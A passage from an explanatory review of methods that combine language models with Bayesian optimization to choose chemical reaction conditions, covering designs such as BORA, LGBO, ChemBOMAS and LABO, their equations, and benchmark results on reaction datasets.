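Progress counts as stalled after a run of steps in which the best result never improves by as much as 5%. The initial length of this run is $2\sqrt{d}$, rounded up, where $d$ is the number of variables. For ten variables that gives seven steps. BORA then shortens or lengthens the wait according to a trust score, which is the average of the scores for the model's last three interventions. An intervention scores 1 if it produces a new best result. Otherwise its score is

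$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r/|y_{\text{best}}|}},$$

where $r$ is the best new result minus the previous best. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Trust starts at 0.9. If the model's best experiment in the first intervention reaches only half the previous best, the intervention scores 0.38 and trust falls to 0.64, the average of 0.9 and 0.38. BORA multiplies the change in trust by 15, rounds down, and subtracts the result from the waiting time, which rises from 7 steps to 11. If the model had found a new best result instead, trust would have risen to 0.95, and the wait would have stayed at 7 steps because the multiplied change rounds down to zero.

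The score measures only the quality of the results. If outcomes cannot be negative, it never falls below 0.27, even when the model's experiments produce nothing. A model that kept suggesting hazardous mixtures with excellent yields would score higher and intervene more often. One variant of LLINBO (2025) instead accepts a suggestion only if its acquisition score is close to the best available, but that score also measures promise rather than safety.

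The printed examples illustrate what the model contributes. Partway through one hydrogen run, its output stated that the highest rate so far, 18.24 µmol/h, came from combining L-cysteine with a polymer photocatalyst called P10, and that mixtures with a lot of the dye methylene blue gave low rates. It then proposed four new mixtures. In a solar-panel task, the best output had come from a 20 kW system, but the model selected systems of 1.62 and 2.79 kW from the optimizer's five candidates. Either all five were small or the model chose badly. Its written rationale, that these settings could provide insights, would apply to almost any experiment.

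### How well BORA did

The hydrogen task comes from Burger and colleagues (2020), who used a mobile robot to search a space of more than 98 million possible mixtures for the one that releases hydrogen fastest under light. Cissé and colleagues simulated the experiments instead of running new ones, using a GP fitted to 1,119 of the original measurements. Each method could run 105 simulated experiments, and the results are averages over 10 repeats.

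BORA's cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best possible result across all its experiments, was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, a form of BO that starts with one fixed belief about where the optimum lies. This figure describes the campaign as a whole, not how much more hydrogen BORA's best mixture produced. GPT-4o-mini also supplied ColaBO's belief, working from the same task description, so the difference mostly reflects the benefit of consulting a language model repeatedly. BORA also outperformed HypBO, which on this task used what experts had known before the original campaign. That comparison is a better test of the model against human knowledge.

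BORA's advantage over ColaBO is less certain across all six tasks. BORA had lower average cumulative regret on five of them, but a sign test, which is based only on how often one method beats the other, gave a p-value of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for HypBO. With only six tasks, such a test is unlikely to detect a difference unless one method wins on all of them. The hydrogen task may also have favored the language model, because Burger's study was well known by the time GPT-4o-mini appeared and the experiment card already described P10 as having a good hydrogen evolution rate.

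Cissé and colleagues also let the model choose every experiment. The model started well on the hydrogen task but soon stagnated, and BORA's best result was up to 67% higher. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, however, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that optimizers consisting only of a language model did best when they chose one experiment at a time. According to the University of Liverpool, they beat both BO and the hybrids in some cases. The study's supplement contains a proof that BORA converges to BO as the campaign grows without limit, but this gives little assurance about performance in the first five experiments.

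### Reasoning BO

*Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a role close to BORA's third action, but in every round. The model proposes the first experiments from a description of the task. After that, the optimizer generates five candidates by maximizing a batch version of expected improvement, and the model selects three to run. It chooses them based on the results so far, its earlier hypotheses and notes retrieved from a growing database.

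Yang and colleagues stopped the model from generating later candidates in case it hallucinated them or reproduced benchmark results from its training data. The second risk remains even when the model only selects, since it can use memorized results to pick a good ligand from five candidates. The prompts instruct the model not to do this, but they can't remove the memorized results.

The prompt for the later rounds also fits poorly with this design. It lists the optimizer's candidates, then asks for three to five hypotheses with at least one experiment for each, but does not require those experiments to come from the list. BORA's prompt for the same job explicitly requires the model to choose from the optimizer's suggestions. In Reasoning BO, the restriction to five candidates therefore seems to depend on the surrounding software. The published algorithm restricts each round to candidates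 that the optimizer recommended, so if the code follows it, experiments from outside the list are never run.

The results for direct arylation, a reaction that joins two ring systems without first activating both of them, need some untangling, because the paper contains several pairs of yields:

| Where the figures appear | Reasoning BO (%) | Compared with (%) | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
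| Introduction | 94.39 | 76.60, ordinary BO | Final yield |
| Introduction and a test of the starting points | 66.08 | 21.62, ordinary BO | First round |
| Results table | 60.07 | 43.62, ordinary BO; 25.20, CMA-ES | First iteration |
| Abstract | 60.7 | 25.2, "traditional BO" | Not stated |

The abstract's figures of 60.7 and 25.2 almost certainly come from the first-iteration column of the results table. If so, 60.7 is a misprint of 60.07, and 25.2 belongs to CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, rather than to BO. For the whole campaign, the figures to quote are 94.39% against 76.60%, a difference of about 18 percentage points. The size of the early advantage is much less clear, since it is 16 points in the results table but 44 in the test of the starting points.

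That test combined each method's starting points with the other's later rounds. Ordinary BO did better than usual when it started from the model's experiments, but it did not match the full system. Letting the model select candidates in the later rounds also helped, whichever starting points were used, so the benefit did not come only from the warm start. On a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, where the two methods started at a similar level, Reasoning BO finished at 95.06% and ordinary BO at 84.68%.

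These are averages over 10 repeats on published datasets. The stated limit is 30 experiments, but one result refers to 90 observations, so the limit is probably 30 rounds of three. The results also depended on the language model. The main experiments used QwQ-Plus, a medium-sized reasoning model, and DeepSeek did about as well on the two chemical tasks in that comparison. A small distilled model with 7 billion parameters performed about the same as ordinary BO.

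### Choosing from a fixed pool

Two hybrids from 2026 avoid the problem of free-form suggestions by working from a complete list of permitted experiments. *CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short program that scores every untested condition on the list. Several conventional numerical methods rank the same conditions, and their combined ranking supplies a default choice. The program's top choice becomes the alternative, unless a refinement step replaces it with another condition from the list. A fixed rule, the gate, compares the two and runs the alternative only if the numerical evidence supports it strongly enough. The default also runs if the model's program fails its software checks and no earlier version can replace it.

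In one replay of published data, the alternative was second in the combined ranking, and four numerical methods supported it. The gate accepted it, and the best conversion rose from 91.71% to 93.42%. Such interventions were uncommon. On the two tasks where Liu and colleagues counted them, the gate chose the alternative in 52 and 36 of 300 decisions.

The gate seems important to CARE's performance. The researchers replayed eight reaction-optimization tasks 30 times each, starting each run with five given conditions and selecting ten more. CARE, using GPT-5.4, came first on every task. On direct arylation, its best condition was on average 8.3% of the full yield range below the optimum, compared with 14.5% for the best competitor. When the model's program chose the experiments directly, with no default and no gate, CARE's gap from the optimum grew by 6.5 percentage points on direct arylation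 and 11 points on an amide-coupling task.

CARE chooses every experiment from the list, so neither the program nor the gate can introduce a new reagent. Liu and colleagues note that their tests did not model safety or reagent availability. The checks on the program test only whether it returns a valid score for each condition, so it may rank a dangerous combination first if the list contains one.

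In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) used their method, BO-ICL, in the laboratory. The language model is the surrogate, as in the original LLAMBO, but the acquisition function selects from a fixed pool of written procedures. The model also drafts procedures, which the software uses to look up similar ones in the pool. A draft can therefore influence which procedures the optimizer considers without being run as an experiment itself.

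Researchers used BO-ICL to search for catalysts that convert carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide. In a pool of 3,720 platinum catalysts, it found conditions close to the thermodynamic limit within six iterations. A second pool had 360,000 possible experiments, limited to abundant and safe metals. The researchers also left out iron, copper, nickel and cobalt, whose high activity would have made the task too easy for an expert. After two seed experiments and eight selected by BO-ICL, the best catalyst gave a yield of 18.0%, against a limit of about 23%. The researchers excluded unsafe metals when they built the pool, so this constraint did not depend on the language model or the acquisition function.

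These campaigns show that the method works with real experiments, but not that a language model makes a better surrogate than a GP. On a published set of about 12,800 methane-coupling experiments, GPT-4o and a GP using text embeddings both reached the top 1% after about 10 selections. After 30 selections, GPT-4o had found the 12th-best procedure on average, while the GP had found the 33rd-best. Ramos and colleagues had to rescale the uncertainty by a factor of five, which shows the model's estimates were poorly calibrated.

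One test of whether BO-ICL was learning from the data assigned random outcomes to the methane experiments, and BO-ICL did no better than random search. This doesn't settle whether it was learning, because a model that ignored the results and relied on memorized chemistry would also fail on random outcomes. A test on alloy data published after GPT-4o's training cutoff is more convincing. BO-ICL again reached the top 1% of candidates, though the GP did about as well.

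Hur and Lee propose a different arrangement for antibody production, in which an agent would suggest promising regions, rank them using past results and remove infeasible designs before any are run. They have not tested it yet, but they plan to measure how often the agent makes infeasible proposals, which would be useful to know for the other arrangements too.

### Who makes the final selection

An acquisition function does not choose the first experiments in any of these designs. The later selections vary much more:

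| Design | What the model outputs | Who selects the later experiments | Do the first experiments pass through the acquisition function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMBO | Starting points, candidates and, in the original, predicted outcomes | An acquisition function, but only among the model's candidates | No, the model writes them |
| BORA | Five starting points, then new experiments or a choice of two from five | The optimizer, the model, or the model from the optimizer's list, depending on uncertainty and progress | No, the model writes them |
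| Reasoning BO | Starting points, then a choice of three from five | The model, from the optimizer's list | No, the model writes them |
| CARE | A program that scores every condition in a fixed pool | A gate, between a numerical default and an alternative based on the program | No, the test supplies five conditions |
| BO-ICL | Predicted outcomes with uncertainties, and draft procedures for looking up similar ones | An acquisition function, from a fixed pool | No, the larger catalyst campaign began with two seed experiments |

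## How does a language model supply a prior?

A language model can influence a campaign by supplying a prior instead of proposing experiments. The prior is an estimate of which conditions are good, and the optimizer combines it with the measurements. The optimizer still scores the experiments in its search space and picks one, but the scores depend partly on the prior. Because the prior may be wrong, a design's performance depends on how strongly it applies the prior and how soon the measurements can outweigh it.

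### Raising the predictions in a promising region

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LGBO, which prompts the language model for a preference in every round. The program sends the model a description of the task, the results so far and its own reasoning from the previous round. The model returns either a single set of conditions or a box-shaped region, plus a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. For the flow reactor, the output might be an inlet temperature of 60 to 80 °C and a concentration of 0.5 to 0.8 mol/L, with a confidence of 0.7.

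LGBO covers the region with a grid of points $x_1,\dots,x_G$ and gives each one a weight $a_g$, usually $1/G$. (For a single set of conditions, the weights fade with distance from it.) It then shifts the GP's predicted mean at every $x$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} a_g\,k(x,x_g), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}}.$$

Here $k$ is the GP's covariance given the results so far, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of its values for each pair of grid points. Predicted values for conditions outside the region also rise if the GP treats those conditions as similar to the ones inside. The predicted uncertainty stays the same, and the acquisition function then selects an experiment as usual.

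### How far a preference can move a prediction

The formula for $\lambda$ limits the language model's influence. Let $A = \sum_g a_g f(x_g)$ be the weighted average outcome over the region. The sum in the shift is then the covariance between $f(x)$ and $A$, and $a^{\top}\Sigma a$ is the variance of $A$. The shift at $x$ is therefore

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),A)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A)}} = c\,r(x)\,\sigma(x),$$

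where $r(x)$ is the correlation between the outcome at $x$ and the regional average, and $\sigma(x)$ is the GP's standard deviation at $x$. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the shift is at most $c$ standard deviations. Since $c$ is at most 1, the model can never move a prediction by more than one of its own standard deviations.

The bound also holds if the software shifts the prior mean before fitting the GP to the data, because the two orders give the same result. The bound would fail if the software computed the shift from the original kernel and added it to a mean already fitted to the data.

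The three candidates from the earlier UCB example show the effect. Suppose the language model recommends a region around C, the candidate far from all data:

| Candidate | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | Correlation with the region | UCB, no preference | UCB, c = 0.5 | UCB, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 2 | 0 | 77 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| B | 66 | 10 | 0.2 | 86 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
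| C | 55 | 12 | 0.9 | 79 | 84.4 | 89.8 |

With a confidence of 0.5, UCB still selects B. It switches to C once the confidence passes about 0.8.

The language model has little influence close to well-measured conditions, where the standard deviation is small, and much more at the start of a campaign. If the GP begins with a standard deviation of 20 points, a fully confident language model can raise a prediction by up to 20 points. If the GP overstates its uncertainty, the language model has too much influence.

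Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to side with background knowledge when it conflicts with past results. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the GP already accounts for the results. But a model that follows the instruction may recommend the same poor region round after round, and its influence there will fade only as experiments shrink the uncertainty. (The paper's regret theorem covers only a simpler version, in which the preference stays fixed for the whole campaign.)

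The bound does not apply to the first two experiments, which the language model writes itself.

### LGBO in the laboratory

Yuan and colleagues tested LGBO on electrolytes for iron–chromium flow batteries, which store energy in dissolved metal salts. They varied the concentrations of hydrochloric acid and the two metal chlorides, and combined the measurements into one weighted score. LGBO passed 90% of the best observed score within six rounds, while ordinary BO and LLAMBO needed more than ten. The true optimum is unknown, so the best observed score may not be the best possible. No benchmark dataset existed for this system, so the language model is unlikely to have memorized the answer.

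LLAMBO and LGBO started from the same suggested experiments, so the warm start alone cannot explain the difference between them. Both also used a GP surrogate here, unlike the original LLAMBO.

To test whether the language model's advice mattered, the team replaced its regions with random ones of the same size and confidence. The test used published data from a liquid chromatography system with six adjustable settings, and LGBO started from the same Sobol points as ordinary BO. The random regions slowed the early search and made the optimizer spend more rounds exploring. So the benefit came from the content of the advice, and bad advice wasted experiments even though the shift was bounded. However, the test used only one dataset, which was noisy, and every method's results fluctuated a lot.

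### Turning comparisons into a shortlist

Patel, Li and colleagues at the drug company Sanofi obtained a prior in a different way, by asking a language model thousands of multiple-choice questions (*Distilling and exploiting quantitative insights from large language models*, 2026). They used six published datasets, covering five Buchwald–Hartwig reactions with 792 experiments each and a direct arylation with 1,728. They paired the experiments at random and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of the two would give the higher yield. Each dataset needed about 8,000 questions, far more than a human expert would answer.

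The answers were better than chance, but not by much. In the preprint, Patel, Moayedpour and colleagues (2025) report accuracies between 55.9% and 73.1%, depending on the dataset. The model's explanations relied on simple properties, such as the strength of a base or the polarity of a solvent.

Next, the team converted the answers into a utility function $g(x)$, which gives every experiment a single score. The method assumes that the language model prefers experiment $j$ to experiment $k$ with probability

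$$\Pr(j \text{ preferred to } k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x_j)-g(x_k)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A difference of 1 in utility corresponds to a 76% chance of preferring the experiment with the higher utility, and a difference of 2 to a 92% chance. The software fits the utilities to all the answers together. Because $g$ is a GP, similar experiments tend to get similar utilities, so one wrong answer has little effect if the model answered related questions correctly.

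The optimizer uses the utilities only to make a shortlist. It multiplies expected improvement by 1 for experiments with utilities above a cutoff and by 0 for the rest. According to the supplement by Patel and colleagues, the first 30 experiments must come from the top 15% by utility, or about 119 of the 792 experiments in a Buchwald–Hartwig dataset. The next ten may come from anywhere except the bottom 15%. After that, the whole search space is available.

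The researchers chose a hard cutoff because the exact utilities were unreliable. In several datasets, the experiments fell into two or three clusters. Clusters with higher utilities had higher average yields, but within a cluster, utility predicted yield poorly.

The table shows the average number of experiments needed to find the best yield, over 50 runs per method:

| Dataset | Correlation between utility and yield | Ordinary BO | BO with the shortlist |
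|---|---|---|---|
| Buchwald–Hartwig 1 | 0.55 | 32 | 13 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 2 | 0.63 | 22 | 11 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 3 | 0.67 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 4 | 0.22 | 19 (to 99% of the best yield) | 9 (to 99% of the best yield) |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 5 | 0.49 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Direct arylation | 0.48 | 89 | 33 |

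The preprint's abstract describes this as an improvement on four of the six datasets. The final paper's abstract says "a majority", but the results for these six are the same. Patel and colleagues added three amide-coupling datasets published in 2025, after the language model's training cutoff. The shortlist reduced the number of experiments on all three, and by more than half on two of them, which brings the total to seven improved datasets out of nine.

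The new datasets are the best evidence in the paper because memorization is unlikely to explain the results on them and the team did not use them to choose the cutoffs. The team chose cutoffs that worked well on the five Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, so the direct arylation was not used either.

The dataset with the lowest correlation showed a benefit, but the one with the highest did not. A shortlist only needs to contain some of the best conditions, so correlation over the whole dataset may not be a good predictor of how useful the shortlist is.

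If the best conditions are not on the shortlist, the optimizer cannot try them until experiment 31 at the earliest, whatever the data show, so a chemist with a budget of 20 experiments would never test them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the model's reasoning were consistently wrong, and suggest comparing the utilities with the first few results. This check would be imperfect, because those results would all come from the shortlist and reveal little about the other 85% of conditions.

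Asking the model for comparisons worked better than asking it to predict yields directly. Its yield predictions did not correlate positively with the measurements. In *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*, Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for tuning machine-learning models. A prior built from the language model's guesses about where the optimum is led to lower regret than one built from its predictions of individual scores.

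### Dividing up the reagent lists

ChemBOMAS (Han, Ai and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of knowledge. One language model sorts the reagents into groups, and another predicts yields.

The first model, GPT-4o, works from a fixed list for each type of reagent. It ranks the types by importance to the reaction, using papers, databases and web searches. It then sorts each list into at most three groups of reagents with similar properties, such as bulky and less bulky ligands. Each subspace combines one group from each list, so four lists with three groups each would give 81 subspaces. Together the subspaces cover the original search space exactly, so the model adds no reagents and permanently removes none.

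To choose a subspace, the program works through the lists in order of importance and scores each group by

$$\bar{R} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average result in the group, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to the branch above it, and $C$ is 20 in the tests. Suppose one group has averaged 60% over ten visits and another gave 45% on its only visit. They score 69.8 and 76.0, so the program goes back to the second group. A group that the language model's sorting has put at a disadvantage therefore gets more chances, although in any one round the optimizer considers only the selected subspaces.

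### Adding results that nobody measured

The second model in ChemBOMAS is a version of LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues first trained it on about 50,000 reactions to predict conditions, then fine-tuned it on the measured yields of 1% of each dataset. It predicts a yield for every untested experiment, and the program adds these predictions, called pseudo-data, to the GP's data as if they were measured results.

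The predictions were poor. Their $R^2$, the share of the variation in yield that they explain, was 0.20 on the Suzuki dataset, 0.13 on direct arylation and 0.20 on Buchwald–Hartwig, though another table in the paper gives 0.10 for the last of these. The typical error, calculated from the reported mean squared errors, was about 25 percentage points. Always predicting the average yield would give an $R^2$ of 0. GPT-5 without fine-tuning did much worse than these predictions, with an $R^2$ between −0.55 and −1.04.

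Unlike LGBO's shift, pseudo-data also reduce a GP's uncertainty. Take the earlier GP with a prior mean of 40%, a standard deviation of 20 points and measurement noise of 5 points. A pseudo-result of 70% raises the prediction at that point to 68.2% and cuts the standard deviation to 4.9 points. If the pseudo-result were instead assigned an error of 25 points, the GP would predict 51.7% with a standard deviation of 15.6. Han and colleagues appear to fit a single noise level to real and predicted results together, so the GP cannot treat the real ones as more reliable.

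The program reduces the problem by deleting pseudo-data as the campaign goes on. After each new measurement, it removes the pseudo-results for very similar experiments. It also discards others at random, starting with those that have the highest predicted yields.

The benchmarks compare the full system with versions that lack one or both parts:

| Dataset | Highest yield in the data (%) | Neither part (%) | Groups only (%) | Pseudo-data only (%) | Full ChemBOMAS (%) |
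|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | 96.15 | 83.16 | 82.65 | 88.98 | 96.15 |
| Direct arylation | 84.65 | 80.45 | 80.65 | 79.67 | 81.26 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, subset 1 | 80.91 | 78.86 | 79.90 | 79.63 | 80.00 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, subset 2 | 56.81 | 56.29 | 55.53 | 56.81 | 56.81 |

The full ChemBOMAS system reached a much higher final yield than ordinary BO only on the Suzuki dataset. On the other three, it won by about one percentage point or less. Its advantage was larger at the start. On the first Buchwald–Hartwig subset, for example, ChemBOMAS began at 75.55% and ordinary BO at 45.39%. ChemBOMAS found the best Suzuki conditions in three rounds of five experiments, but only after using about 50 measured yields for fine-tuning.

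The benchmark data are also hard to identify. Han and colleagues list 3,678 entries for direct arylation, but the reagents and conditions they describe give 1,728 combinations. Their results may therefore not be comparable with others for the same reaction.

In the laboratory, ChemBOMAS optimized a new palladium-catalysed coupling for a pharmaceutical company, using a tenth of the usual amount of catalyst. It reached a yield of 96% after 43 experiments, whereas a chemist who varied one factor at a time had reached 15%. But the first batch of 14 experiments had already reached 90%, when the program had no pseudo-data or surrogate and picked conditions evenly from the different groups. When the team repeated this first step ten times, 11 of the 140 experiments gave yields above 80%. Good conditions were evidently not very rare, so a comparison with an ordinary Latin hypercube start would have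 been more informative than one with the chemist.

Han and colleagues warn that ChemBOMAS has no explicit safety or feasibility constraints and could recommend hazardous conditions.

### Treating predictions as a cheaper measurement

LABO, from Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, also collects predictions from a language model but keeps them apart from the measurements. It assumes that the real outcome is

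$$f_R(x) = \rho f_L(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $f_L$ is the language model's prediction, $\rho$ is a scaling factor and $\delta$ is the remaining error. One GP learns $f_L$ from the predictions. A second learns $\delta$ from the experiments where both a prediction and a measurement exist. If the language model always overestimates yields in one solvent, the second GP can learn to correct for it.

LABO starts with 50 predictions spread over the search space. In each round, the acquisition function proposes experiments and the program asks the language model to predict their outcomes. A laboratory experiment follows only if the error term accounts for more than three quarters of the uncertainty. If $s_L$ and $s_\delta$ are the standard deviations that the two GPs give for $f_L$ and $\delta$ at the proposed conditions, the test is

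$$\frac{s_\delta^2}{s_\delta^2+(\rho\,s_L)^2} > 0.75.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and the error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation of $f_L$ is also 10, the ratio is 0.61 and the program uses the prediction instead of running the experiment. If further predictions reduce the standard deviation of $f_L$ to 5, the ratio rises to 0.86 and the program runs the experiment. Because the rule compares these two sources of uncertainty, it avoids experiments when querying the language model again could still help.

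With the same number of real experiments, LABO found better results than ordinary BO and three other language-model designs across six tasks, including the flow battery. On a 14-variable task with porous materials, replacing the language model's predictions with random numbers slowed the search and worsened the final result. Ordinary BO also did worse than LABO when it started from the same experiments. So predictions of individual outcomes can be useful, at least when the language model is given past results and a GP corrects its errors.

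### Learning which reactions are alike

A language model can also contribute to the GP's kernel, as BoChemian does with text embeddings of written procedures. This prior determines how much each result changes the predictions for other experiments, such as one with a chemically similar solvent, but it does not favor any experiment before the first measurement.

General-purpose embeddings may not reflect chemical similarity. In GOLLuM, Ranković and Schwaller adjust the language model's weights during the campaign, using the same measure of fit they use to set the GP's kernel. This moves reactions with similar yields closer together in the embedding space and those with different yields further apart. In one example, high-yielding aryl iodides separated from low-yielding aryl chlorides.

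On five Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, BO with fixed embeddings from the T5 language model found 24% of the top reactions (the best 5% in each dataset) within 50 iterations. GOLLuM raised this to 43%. BO with a fingerprint designed for reactions reached 38%, so much of GOLLuM's improvement over the fixed embeddings only made up for a poor starting representation. GOLLuM came first on half of the 19 benchmarks and second on the rest.

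### Reweighting experiments or removing them

LGBO and GOLLuM leave every experiment in the search space available in every round. A wrong belief can delay a good experiment, but the experiment can still be selected if its acquisition score is high enough. The Sanofi shortlist sets the score of excluded experiments to zero, so no result can lead to their selection until the cutoff changes. ChemBOMAS falls between these approaches because it excludes whole subspaces in one round but can return to them in the next.

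Reweighting experiments can at first be almost as severe as removing them. Karagözlü and colleagues multiply the acquisition function by the language model's prior for the location of the optimum, raised to a power that shrinks as results accumulate. In their tests on mathematical functions, an experiment that the prior gave almost no chance of being the optimum kept only 0.01% of its score after five evaluations, but 16% after 29. Because the weight never reaches zero and its influence fades, the optimizer can recover from a wrong prior without anybody deciding when to lift a restriction.

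Neither approach can add an experiment to the search space. But a shortlist based on expected yield is not a safety measure, since it may discard mild conditions and keep hazardous ones. The optimizer still needs its known constraints, and these can conflict with the prior. (Applying the same devices to a safety constraint, rather than to yield, could change which experiments the optimizer considers safe.)

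Suppose the language model recommends running the flow reactor at an inlet temperature of 80 to 100 °C and a concentration of 1.5 to 2 mol/L. Even at 80 °C and 1.5 mol/L, the reactor could reach 205 °C, so the adiabatic rule forbids the whole region. A prior that only reweights conditions would raise the predictions in and just outside the region, so the optimizer would probably test permitted conditions close to the limit. A prior that removed everything outside the region would leave no permitted conditions to run. The software would then have to relax either the prior or the rule, and its programmer needs to make sure it always relaxes the prior.

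## Do language models help the optimizer find better reaction conditions?

Language models usually help at the start of a campaign, but the evidence that they help later is mixed. Most results so far come from the developers of each hybrid method, and BORA, LGBO and ChemBOMAS all beat ordinary BO in the papers that introduced them. Most broader comparisons test BO against a language model that chooses every experiment itself. They measure what the model knows and how well it learns from results, the two things a hybrid could gain from it.

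### Twenty experiments on six reaction datasets

MacKnight and colleagues compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with random selection and six versions of BO. Each BO version paired one of three acquisition functions with either one-hot encoding or computed molecular properties. They ran each method for 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on every dataset, taking the results from a table of published measurements.

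| Dataset | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, conversion | 960 | Random selection came close to 100%, so the methods are hard to tell apart |
| Suzuki, yield | 3,696 | BO did well, and the best language models matched or beat it |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 4,608 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly beat BO |
| Reductive amination | 768 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly beat BO |
| Amide coupling | 648 | The best language models matched or beat BO |
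| Chan–Lam coupling, two objectives | 5,684 measurements of 1,920 combinations | BO did best |

(The paper's abstract gives 768 as the smallest size, but three acids, three amines and 72 sets of conditions make 648 amide couplings.)

Random selection can be a strong competitor when good conditions are not too rare. If 5% of the conditions are good, 20 random experiments have a 64% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are good, the chance falls to 18%, and chemical knowledge becomes much more useful. On the Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination datasets, the effect size was above 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no difference, so a campaign run by the language model beat a BO campaign more than three times out of four, leaving ties aside.

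A budget of 20 experiments favors methods that start well. In the ActMOF simulation, a random start delayed BO by about 10 to 15 iterations, which would be most of a campaign here. The comparison is therefore good evidence about short campaigns but weak evidence about long ones.

It is unclear why BO outperformed the language models on the Chan–Lam dataset. The dataset has two objectives, inconsistent repeat measurements, and relatively little-studied chemistry, any of which could have hurt the language models. The benchmark also did not test MacKnight and colleagues' advice to use BO for continuous variables, because all six datasets consist of lists of options.

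### Shuffling the results

Good scores over 20 experiments may come from chemical knowledge alone. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) used the shuffled-results test mentioned earlier to check whether a language-model agent, BioDiscoveryAgent, learned from its experiments. The agent chooses genes to switch off in human cells and looks for "hits", the genes whose loss has a large effect on the cell. In each of five rounds, it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000. In the shuffled version, the program randomly reassigned the results among the tested genes before showing them to the agent.

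The table adds up the hits from five datasets, using averages over five runs:

| Language model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen 2 (7 billion parameters) | 139 | 150 |

Random selection found 152 hits, so a model with no useful knowledge and no ability to learn would have done about as well as Qwen. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence. Claude's result is much stronger evidence, because Claude found far more hits than random selection and still gained nothing from the true results.

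This test is narrower than some later accounts suggest. It involved genes, not reactions, and Gupta and colleagues shuffled results only for BioDiscoveryAgent. They discuss LLAMBO as a similar design but did not run the test on it, contrary to Hur and Lee's description.

The team then gave the language model a smaller job. In their hybrid, LLMNN, the model names five genes, and a program fills the batch with untested genes that have similar embeddings. With Claude 4 Sonnet, LLMNN found 416 or 454 hits, depending on whether the prompt asked for explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet found 293 when it ran BioDiscoveryAgent with a tool for finding similar genes. When random genes replaced the ones Claude named, the total fell to 240. So the model's knowledge was useful once software took over the rest of the search. (Möller and colleagues call this an explicit acquisition step, but LLMNN has no surrogate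 and computes no uncertainty.)

Among the statistical methods, linear UCB, which fits a linear model and applies the UCB rule, found 421 hits, about as many as LLMNN. A GP found 241, most of them on a single dataset. Linear UCB beat LLMNN on two of three molecular-property datasets when both used the same kind of molecular embeddings.

### Newer models respond to results, often too strongly

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on seven datasets covering reaction conditions, catalysts, proteins, peptides and molecular design. Besides final scores, the study examined each model's reasoning during a campaign. A second language model read that reasoning and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of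 the best candidate.

They then checked whether these beliefs changed as a rational person's would. A chemist who expects to think better of a ligand tomorrow should already think better of it today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next change of mind. The models failed this test. Options they rated highly tended to fall after new results, and options they rated poorly tended to rise. Their beliefs also moved further than the data justified. (Noise in the estimated beliefs can produce the same pattern, so the team corrected for it.)

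The models responded strongly to the results. The largest change came after the first batch, which seems to have overridden most of their initial assumptions.

The language models responded to results, but they were still not good optimizers. On a scale where random selection scores 0 and the best statistical model scores 1, no language model setup reached an average of 1 across the seven datasets. Language models beat the best statistical model on two datasets, one of molecules for organic solar cells and one of self-assembling peptides. Giving the language models a tool that reported a statistical model's predictions and uncertainties did not reliably improve their scores.

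The main problem was that the models searched too narrowly. Exploration appeared in 92% of their reasoning, but they kept generating candidates similar to those already in the prompt. When Akke and colleagues removed the past experiments from the prompt, the models explored again.

MacKnight and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their language models explored more than BO. But they measured exploration by how evenly a campaign used the options for each variable. Twenty experiments that use each of four solvents five times score 1, while 20 that use one solvent 17 times and the other three once each score 0.42. A search that changes one reagent at a time can eventually use every option evenly while each new experiment stays close to an earlier one. Such a search would score as broad on this measure, even though it would count as narrow in Akke and colleagues' study. The two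 studies also used different models and datasets, so the difference in measures may be only part of the explanation.

### A test that hid the chemistry

The clearest evidence that a language model can benefit from results comes from a task in which it had little other information. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue food dyes with water to match target light absorbances at three wavelengths. The four volumes had to add up to 250 µL, so the BO software varied the three dye volumes and made up the rest with water.

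The competing agent used Claude Opus 5 and could write and run Python code. Its prompt called the inputs $x$ and the outputs $y$ and did not mention dyes, so the agent could not draw on any knowledge of color mixing. Each method had 48 experiments per target:

| Target | Experiments BO needed | Experiments the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 |

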